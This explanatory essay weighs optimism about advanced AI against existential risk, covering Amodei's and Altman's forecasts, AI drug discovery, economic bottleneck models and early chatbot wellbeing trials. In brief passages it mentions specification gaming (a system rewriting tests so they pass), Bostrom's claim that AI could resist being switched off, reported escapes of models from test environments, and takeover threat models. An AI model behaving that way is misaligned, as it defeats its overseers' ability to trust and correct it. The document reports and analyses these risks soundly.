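# Optimism about AI and human thriving, weighed against existential risk

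## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosis and scientific research. Today's leading systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Companies increasingly run them as "agents", which carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

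People were arguing about where AI would lead before any such system existed. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that machine intelligence would make humanity look feeble, and the mathematician I. J. Good called AI the last invention humanity would need to make. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, the bloggers Rudolf and Florence begin an essay on AI's possible benefits with both remarks, though the remarks could just as well introduce a warning.

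### Two questions, four positions

Calling people optimists or pessimists about AI conflates two questions. The first is how good AI could make human life if its development goes well, and the second is how likely that development is to end in disaster. A person can answer "very good" and "quite likely" without contradicting herself. Her two answers may even rise together, since both depend on how capable she thinks AI will become. A system that could design a cure for a rare cancer in an afternoon could probably design a virus too. Rudolf and Florence, for example, hope for an end to paperwork, easy bargains between people who could never have found each other, and faster progress against involuntary deaths, of which there are more than 50 million a year. They also grant that the plausible risks include human extinction.

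Views on AI can be roughly sorted into four groups, by whether people rate its potential benefit high or low and its danger high or low. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rates both high. He has written at length about the diseases AI could cure, and he wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people who started the AI safety movement, also rates both high, but he considers the danger even greater. He began by hoping for an explosion of machine intelligence and the settlement of the universe, and he now thinks disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. He still sees promise in AI, but he thinks people will not live to benefit from it.

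The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has charted centuries of gains in health, wealth and safety, thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely. He is among those who expect large benefit and little danger, although his optimism is more about human progress in general than about AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen may be the clearer example. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, reads Andreessen's manifesto as saying that hesitation itself causes preventable suffering and death. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow and ordinary change, with AI spreading over decades as electricity did. They expect both benefit and danger to be modest, at least for any period that a person can plan for.

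The remaining position is that AI offers small benefits and poses grave danger. Few prominent theorists hold it, but perhaps many ordinary people do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Since those shares add up to 126%, at least 26% of respondents must have given both answers. But being concerned about a disaster is weaker than believing it is likely, and someone can expect AI to harm her own daily life while still expecting it to help cure diseases, so the figure is only weak evidence of how many people hold this position.

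### What makes a life go well

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers usually sort theories of it into three groups, a division Derek Parfit popularized in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain count. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, and most versions require that what she wants actually happens, not just that she feels satisfied. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not people enjoy or want them.

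A widower who has lost touch with his friends spends his evenings talking to a chatbot. He enjoys it, and his mood has lifted. A hedonist will say that he is better off, provided the pleasure lasts and does not keep him from greater pleasure later. A desire theorist will say that it depends on what he wants. He has entertaining conversation, but if he wants somebody to care about him and the chatbot feels nothing, that desire is unmet, however well cared for he feels. An objective-list theorist can count his enjoyment as a good but will also ask about friendship, and may conclude that he is worse off than a year ago if the chatbot has become his reason for not ringing the neighbours.

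All three could agree on every fact about the man and still disagree about how he is doing, so measuring only his mood cannot settle the matter. They would hardly differ on a cure for cancer, but they would disagree again about a world in which machines do most of the work. Rudolf and Florence ask whether people there would hone a craft and spend time with those they love, or "spend the whole time scrolling". Their own answer is liberal. They would let people choose, and accept a future with less adversity and in some ways less depth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI dangers, lists the loss of purpose as a separate risk, which could affect even people who are safe and comfortable. A hedonist would see little to regret in a life without purpose if it were pleasant. "Flourishing" is a useful word for the broader notion of wellbeing that includes meaning,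 relationships, character and capability as well as mood.

### Catastrophe short of extinction

Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Grey and Segerie distinguish it from catastrophic risk, the risk of harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and from which people can eventually recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, for example, which killed a third of its population.

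On this definition permanence does as much work as the number of deaths. Imagine a government that uses AI to watch everyone and to put down every revolt before it starts. It need not kill many people. If nobody can ever remove it, the loss is existential all the same, because every later generation lives within limits that it had no part in setting and cannot change. Grey and Segerie give such a regime as one example and the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems as another. They also describe a slower route, in which people come to depend on AI and lose their influence over the economy and the state without any system seizing power. A further worry is "value lock-in": AI could fix present moral opinions in place before people have had time to improve on them. (A reader who imagines the moral opinions of 1700 made permanent will see the point.)

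Trial and error, the usual way of making a technology safe, does not work for existential catastrophes because nobody can learn from one afterwards. The definition is also broad enough that forecasts may cover different outcomes. If one expert estimates the probability that AI kills everyone, and another the probability that it kills everyone or permanently sidelines them, the second number should be higher even if the two experts agree about everything.

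### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend and what is good for people. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so what a system learns can differ from what they meant to teach. In "specification gaming", a system follows the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose. For example, a system told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. This is a nuisance with a weak system, but the fear about superintelligence is that people would be unable to notice such failures in time, or to correct them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in IBTimes Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

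An AI system that helps a terrorist meets only half of the definition, because it does what its user intends but is not good for people. Grey and Segerie therefore separate misuse, where humans deliberately do harm with AI, from misalignment, where harm arises despite good intentions. They treat systemic risks, which come from interactions among many systems and institutions, as a third category. Americans seem to worry more about misuse than misalignment. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Even if AI systems always did what their users intended, the larger group's concern would remain.

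### Expected value

Someone who thinks AI could bring both great good and great harm needs a way to weigh one against the other. The usual way is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a woman can expect 40 more good years if AI stays roughly as it is, while superintelligence would give her 100 good years if it went well and kill her at once if it went badly. If the chance of disaster is 10%, going ahead gives her an expected 0.9 × 100 = 90 years, far more than 40. If the chance is 70%, it gives her an expected 30 years, and she should decline. The two options are equal at 60%.

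If the danger stays at 10% but success gives her 44 good years instead of 100, going ahead is worth 0.9 × 44 = 39.6 years, slightly less than she already has. The advice is now against going ahead, although her estimate of the danger hasn't changed. In practice, the two questions need to be kept apart because people can't decide what to do from the probability of disaster alone.

The example is too simple in important ways. It offers only "now" and "never", when waiting a few years might lower the danger. It counts one woman's years and leaves out everyone who might be born later. It also leaves out who is entitled to decide whether to take the risk, which was the subject of much of the anger in September 2026. Mudd adds that people imagine the benefits in vivid detail, such as cured diseases and journeys to other planets, while "loss of control" remains an abstraction that nobody has lived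 through. If she is right, people who judge the stakes by imagining them will tend to underweight the disaster.

### AI in late 2026

Evidence about AI goes out of date within months, so an argument that was fair to the systems of 2024 may be wrong about present ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, scores them on an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of the index, so it is harder for a model to score well because it saw the answers in training. When the current version of the index appeared on 27 October, the best model scored 58. Within weeks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's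 *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. PYMNTS also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. Ability remains uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the new models on 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. Nobody can tell from such scores how far away superintelligence is, but they do rule out the view that AI is a chatbot that only produces plausible text.

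### From Bostrom's book to the alarm of September 2026

The modern dispute took shape with *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that a system much more capable than people could be very hard to control, that a wide range of goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that people should therefore work out how to control such a system before they build one. Yudkowsky and others had been discussing such ideas on a mailing list for years before Bostrom's book brought them to a wide audience. Rudolf and Florence note that, oddly, people in AI safety have since talked less about AI's promise as the technology has come closer. Some thought extinction so near that nothing else mattered, and those who worked on policy did not want to sound like science fiction.

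OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 brought AI to the public's attention, and researchers began to leave AI companies in protest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, quit Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI the next year. The stir in September 2026 was far greater than any these departures caused.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger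 replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade.

Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines. He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outwit people on that scale. He fears systems that improve themselves faster than anyone can supervise. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports him saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but worried about what the pressure to win would do later. People had other reasons for unease. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if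 it failed to control the risks.

Sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction is a way of advertising a powerful product. That explanation fits Coxon badly, since he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. It is harder to tell whether it fits the executives. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The economics blog Noahpinion treats this as a clear sign of sincerity, because a slowdown would let smaller competitors catch up. But they could catch up only if they didn't have to slow down too, and a slowdown that bound everyone could just as well protect the leaders' position. Even if the executives are sincere, they could be wrong about the odds. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill in Congress to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, while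 President Trump resisted the calls to slow down.

The public was uneasy about AI well before the resignation. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of respondents to a June survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Some 71% expected it to lead to fewer jobs. Coxon's warning seems to have changed these general attitudes little. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and the end of September. A Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 39% think AI is having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 respondents, that three-point difference could be chance.

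In the same survey, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about what AI will do for science but fear for their jobs.

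## The case that advanced AI could greatly improve human life

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed account of what AI could do for people, though Amodei also fears the technology. The essay sets the dangers aside and describes how good life could become, and how soon, if everything went right. Amodei says he seldom writes about the benefits, partly because AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI. He also has a commercial interest in the technology he describes, because his company sells it.

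Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system, probably much like today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. The best models of late 2026 fit only part of the description, since even the one that Kan and colleagues ranked first was bad at software engineering. His forecasts count from the day such a system exists, so they are not overdue.

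### What more intelligence would speed up

Amodei takes a position between two views of what a country of geniuses could do. One is that it would cure cancer in a week, and the other is that it would add little because cleverness is no longer what holds science back. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the extra output from one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes gains almost nothing by hiring another pilot, because planes are the limiting factor. Amodei wants people to think about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what limits the task once intelligence is plentiful.

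The first limit on his list is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and even a superintelligent physicist might be stuck until someone built a bigger accelerator. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even enormous computing power would extend predictions only slightly. Laws, habits and governments can also slow progress. Nuclear power worked, for example, but regulation and fear kept it from spreading as it might have. He treats only physical laws as absolute limits.

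He expects the other limits to hold AI back badly at first, then less as it finds ways around them. A clever enough biologist might learn from cells in a dish what now takes a live animal, or redesign clinical trials so that they need fewer patients. In a footnote he applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because something other than intelligence will soon limit progress. Readers who expect superintelligence within a year or two of powerful AI will think this much too cautious. For most of the essay he seems to imagine systems somewhat better than the best humans. If they went far beyond that, both the benefits and the dangers would be larger than he describes.

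### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei claims that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He thinks a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. Many are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from a bacterial defence system.

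He then concludes that talent limits the supply of such discoveries. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many began as small projects that nobody thought promising. Some came surprisingly late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be a general tool for editing genes. If talent is the limit, millions of talented AIs might make such discoveries ten times as fast, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments would have to go right the first time.

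The historical argument is suggestive but not strong. A 25-year delay in noticing something doesn't show that smarter people would have noticed it sooner, since they may also have lacked the tools. Cheap genome sequencing is on Amodei's list of great discoveries, and it probably helped with several of the others. He admits that much of this is a guess, based partly on his years as a biologist.

He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, and prevent Alzheimer's. He also thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledges, most of the earlier rise came from saving children from disease, whereas the next doubling would require slowing ageing.

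New treatments would still have to pass clinical trials. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small effect. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the effect was so large. He thinks more effective drugs would get through trials and approval in perhaps about a year for the same reason.

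### Where Amodei is less sure

He is nearly as hopeful about the mind as about the body. He expects most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, to become curable, though he says he is no expert in psychiatry. He also thinks people without mental illness could more often have the best human experiences, such as creative inspiration or deep compassion, which are now rare.

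Poverty is harder, because economies depend on people and institutions. He hopes that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for the economy is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in the same period. At that rate, the $2,000 per head he gives for the region would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, or less if the population grows too. China's figure is around $13,000, so his claim roughly holds only at the ten-year end of the range.

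He sees no strong reason to expect AI to help with peace and government. A dictator's police and propagandists can use it as readily as anyone else, and he thinks people will have to fight for the outcome they want. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that support it. Others may regard such a race as part of the danger. He has no firm forecast about work and meaning, although he is fairly relaxed about meaning and more worried about how people will earn a living.

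The essay is therefore much less uniformly optimistic than its reputation suggests. It is most optimistic about biology and neuroscience, where success depends most on discovery and least on persuading people.

### Altman's version

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman describes a future similar to Amodei's but argues for it less. Amodei imagined a future date on which powerful AI exists, while Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that people would experience it as a series of wonders that soon become routine. He expected systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He thinks intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s, and that people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

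Altman and Amodei differ mainly in what they expect to hold progress back. Altman stresses self-reinforcing loops, in which AI speeds up AI research, profits pay for more data centres, and robots might one day build more robots and chip factories. This partly answers Amodei's point about the speed of the physical world, since a supply chain run by robots would relieve some shortages. Altman also suggests that a decade's research might be done in a year, "or a month". A year would match Amodei's tenfold speed-up, but a month would be 120 times normal speed, more than Amodei thinks possible in biology. Altman is talking about AI research, where experiments can run on a computer. His essay doesn't show that the same speed-up is possible when testing a drug whose effect on patients' lungs takes a year to measure.

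Altman says a good outcome depends on solving alignment and then spreading access to superintelligence widely. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that this isn't nearly enough. He complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be.

### One drug, from target to patient

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, for no known reason, until patients struggle to breathe. Existing drugs slow the disease but can't reverse it. Rentosertib, a pill for the disease from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, is a good test of Amodei's argument because the company used AI both to find the drug's target protein and to design the molecule.

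*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (*Nature Biotechnology*, 2024) reports that researchers using AI went from choosing a target protein, TNIK, to naming a candidate drug in roughly 18 months. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, says the same work would have taken three to four years by traditional methods. If so, AI saved one and a half to two and a half years.

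A first trial then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers. In a second, 71 patients at 21 sites in China took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Those on the highest single daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico’s AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* (2024) gives the company's first figure for the placebo group, a loss of 62.3 ml. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives the published figure, a loss of 20.3 ml. This change reduced the drug's advantage over placebo from about 161 ml to 119 ml. Each group had only about 18 patients, so neither estimate is very reliable.

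A larger trial should settle the matter. *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, some 22 months after announcing the smaller trial's results. That gap was longer than the time it took to get from protein to candidate drug. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of the large trial, in 2029 or 2030, if all goes well. Even a much more intelligent AI could not make a 52-week treatment finish sooner, although a better early sign of success might one day let researchers run a shorter trial.

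Amodei suggests that research on ageing may most need reliable biological markers. Results for the drug rentosertib show why these are hard to find. Insilico analysed blood from 42 of the 71 patients with six "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from proteins, and the treated patients appeared biologically younger. At four weeks, the effect was about three years in one dose group. But HealthStat.gr's *Ο ιδρυτής της Insilico πιστεύει πως ένα νέο φάρμακο της εταιρείας μπορεί* reports the researchers' caution that the drug may simply have helped the lungs. The disease changes proteins in the blood, so a drug that eases it could lower the clocks' estimates without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body.

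Officials can shorten some steps without AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now expects one good trial for a new drug by default, although BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* (2026) notes that regulators abroad and those who pay for medicines may still want more. The FDA has also tried a very fast review programme. BioWorld's *Viridian sinks on top-line phase III elegrobart data in TED* (2026) mentions two cancer approvals that came 44 and 55 days after the companies applied. But all of the programme's approvals by then were for supplementary applications, and the fast review starts only after the long trials are over.

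AI may help most in choosing which drugs to test. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) reports that regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates, a share that has hardly changed in decades, and that the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials. Several companies now simulate trials before anyone runs them. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several important trials before the results came out, and has been right in five of six. This is promising, but coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time.

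Amodei's claim depends heavily on how often drug candidates fail. He can reply to rentosertib's slow progress by saying that many drugs could be tested at the same time, so that ten times as many cures arrive even if each takes as long as before. But ten times as many candidates would require ten times as many patients and, at present costs, about $1.4 trillion a year. That's hard to imagine unless far more candidates succeed or trials become much cheaper. Patients would also wait several years for the first new drugs, which is a large part of the 5 to 10 years in Amodei's claim.

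### AI's record in science and medicine by late 2026

The best established achievement is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Amodei takes it as proof that AI can outperform decades of careful human work on an important problem. He also says that it is a narrow tool, and it is quite unlike the "country of geniuses" he envisions.

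Among AI-designed drugs, the strongest evidence is for a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports two large trials in which 61% and 52% of patients taking the drug had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks, against 5% and 4% on placebo. Zasocitinib then beat an approved rival in a direct comparison, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026). More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the share on the rival drug.

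However, both drugs act on the same protein, so nobody needed AI to discover that blocking it helps. AI contributed to a better molecule, which is valuable but much less than the new biology that Amodei hopes for. The process also hasn't been quick, despite the pill's large effect. Takeda, which owns the pill, submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients. Even with a priority review, the FDA plans to decide in early 2027, more than a year after Takeda said that the two main trials had succeeded. A pandemic might speed up the process, but most diseases don't create that urgency.

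As of February 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to Singh. More recent figures are encouraging. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) reports that biotech companies built around AI get 45% of their drugs past the middle stage of trials, compared with 29% across the industry. If that advantage held and nothing else changed, the share of candidates that win approval would rise from about 12% to about 19%. But the data are limited, and the AI companies may have chosen easier diseases.

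Investors are betting on much more than this. Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in a patient, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* (2026). McKinsey, whose report KSL cites, found that the money goes mostly to designing molecules and not to the long trials where drugs usually fail. Investors may know something about future molecules that the public doesn't, but a large investment doesn't show that the drugs work in patients.

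The dispute over an enzyme in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to say what an AI has discovered. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 agents running on the company's language model, Claude, searched a DNA database for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* (2026) reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, work that the company says would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a string of short repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a known enzyme and a mystery protein. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

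Scientists had already identified the enzyme, but Claude seems to have recognized that it belongs to a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. But nobody knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the paper when the company announced it.

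Within days, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had made the discovery independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Mestre says his team has studied the system for four years and has not yet published its findings. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek* (2026) also carries Anthropic's reply that it knows of no earlier published description, that it did not train Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists can't see users' conversations.

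Both sides may be telling the truth, since two groups can find the same thing independently. Amodei said that a Stanford team had described a comparable but distinct system. If Mestre is right that his findings helped Claude, the case for an autonomous AI scientist is weaker. Even if he is wrong, the discovery supports only part of Amodei's argument, by suggesting that AI can search existing data very quickly. Biologists knew of the CRISPR repeats for about 25 years before anyone made a gene editor from the system. Shortening that delay between discovery and use would be the greater achievement, and it is too early to say whether AI can do it.

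### The slowest task

Economists have long studied processes in which one bad part can ruin the whole. They use "weak-link" models, sometimes called O-ring models after the faulty gasket in the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that inputs depend on one another, so a few scarce ones can hold back everything else.

A little arithmetic shows how severe the effect can be. Suppose that progress in medicine, Y, depends equally on designing drugs, x, and testing them, y, and that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. One standard formula is

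Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/y).

At the start, x and y both equal 1, and so does Y. If AI makes design ten times as productive and leaves testing alone, Y rises only to about 1.8. Even if design becomes infinitely productive, Y never goes above 2. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another, is one half here. Whenever it is below one, the task that doesn't improve limits how high the total can go.

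Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, is the best-known sceptic about AI and growth. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise productivity much less than most forecasters expected. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he deliberately limited his estimate to the next ten years and was sceptical of longer-term forecasts about AI's effect on research. His estimate was a useful corrective to the excitement of the time, but it doesn't refute Amodei's argument that a new kind of system will change research itself.

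Other economists have since built research into their models, and many still find bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several of these models. In Jones and Tonetti's, for example, AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, but growth still slows because the tasks left to people improve so slowly. Economists disagree about what the last bottleneck will be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that it could be checking AI's work. Even if AI does 99% of the work, people may have to verify that the work was done properly, and this last 1% would then hold up the rest. For example, a drug recommended by an AI may still need testing before patients can safely take it.

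*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points instead to physical work, which machines often find harder than reasoning. If computing power is limited, people could keep such jobs because automating them is expensive. If it is unlimited, the argument holds only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing power. That is a strong assumption, especially now that robots sort parts in car factories.

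*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments against a huge acceleration in growth. It considers slow automation one of the more compelling, but still unlikely to prevent the acceleration, because bottlenecks disappear once the last tasks are automated. The effect would be spread over many decades only if AI needed far more computing power and data to do every task than to start speeding up the economy. Davidson and colleagues (2026), whom *Bridging Distant Ideas* also summarises, modelled how progress in one field helps others. They found that growth could accelerate without limit even with bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

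The newest work asks the same question about AI research, on which Altman's hopes particularly depend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of data, of computing power for experiments, and of human researchers, if AI lacks their "taste" in choosing problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that growth slows if each doubling of total research effort less than doubles what researchers are trying to improve, because each round of progress then contributes less than the next one requires. It adds that making AI more capable isn't enough, because the number of artificial researchers stays fixed unless AI also becomes cheaper to run.

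Amodei could accept nearly all of this. His own list of limiting factors is a list of bottlenecks, and he disagrees with the pessimists only about how quickly intelligence can find ways around them. The case of rentosertib suggests that medicine's bottlenecks have barely moved so far, but present AI is not the kind he had in mind. His case also doesn't need the whole economy to grow explosively. A cure for Alzheimer's would transform millions of lives even if it barely raised national income. Faster economic growth wouldn't help those patients much if the trials still took ten years.

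### Purpose in a world of abundance

Suppose all the bottlenecks disappear, and machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people. Some critics of the optimists think such a world, however healthy and rich, would leave people with nothing worth doing.

Amodei doubts that people would lose their sense of meaning if AI outperformed them. He says that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys cycling up a mountain even though others are faster, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships rather than economic work. Altman says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs, invented to pass the time because they have plenty to eat, yet those jobs feel important to the people who do them. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us and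 be just as satisfying. He also thinks people will always have an audience, because humans are built to care about what other people do and not much about what machines do.

These replies address the loss of paid work better than the loss of any need for human effort. The farmer might laugh at a modern office worker's job, but somebody depends on her doing it. Nick Bostrom, who also wrote *Superintelligence*, considers the harder case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do practically everything. Even leisure would lose much of its point there, because nobody would need to exercise to stay fit or study to learn if a machine could produce the same result at once.

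Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could have far more pleasure than they do now, and richer experiences of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake, or set themselves goals just to have something to strive for, as players do in a game. Some purposes might remain without people having to invent them. For example, if a man promised his father that he would tend the family garden himself, a robot can't keep the promise for him. Bostrom concedes that purposes based on real need would become rarer, but he doesn't think this makes such a life bad overall.

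A hedonist could be content with that, but a desire theorist's answer depends on what people want. A doctor who has spent her life treating sick children might learn that AI has made her unnecessary because no child falls ill any more. If she wanted children to be well, she has what she wanted, but if she wanted to be the one who healed them, she has lost something that no game can replace. An objective-list theorist who counts achievement as a good may agree that the loss is real, but would hardly want children to fall ill again so that the doctor could feel useful.

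Amodei thinks the economic problem is harder than the problem of meaning. He expects that for a while people will earn more by doing the parts of a job that AI can't. He thinks that in the long run AI will become so cheap and so good that this no longer works, and that society will need another way to share what AI produces. He mentions a universal basic income, but suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. The worry about purpose applies to people who already have a secure share of the abundance, and Amodei admits he doesn't know how everyone would get that share.

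## What studies of today's AI show about wellbeing

Amodei expects powerful AI to make most mental illness curable one day. Today's AI mostly talks, and researchers have begun to test whether talking to it leaves people happier, less lonely or better educated. Their most reliable method is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to the chatbot or to something else so that the groups start out alike. The results depend heavily on what the other group gets, and a chatbot that looks excellent compared with a waiting list can look ordinary compared with another chatbot.

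Researchers often report the difference between two groups as an effect size, *d*, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how much people differ from one another. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

### Depression and anxiety

The best-known trial is of Therabot, a chatbot that Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues prepared by experts. They recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, mostly through advertising on social media. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot, with daily reminders for four weeks and optional use for four more, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

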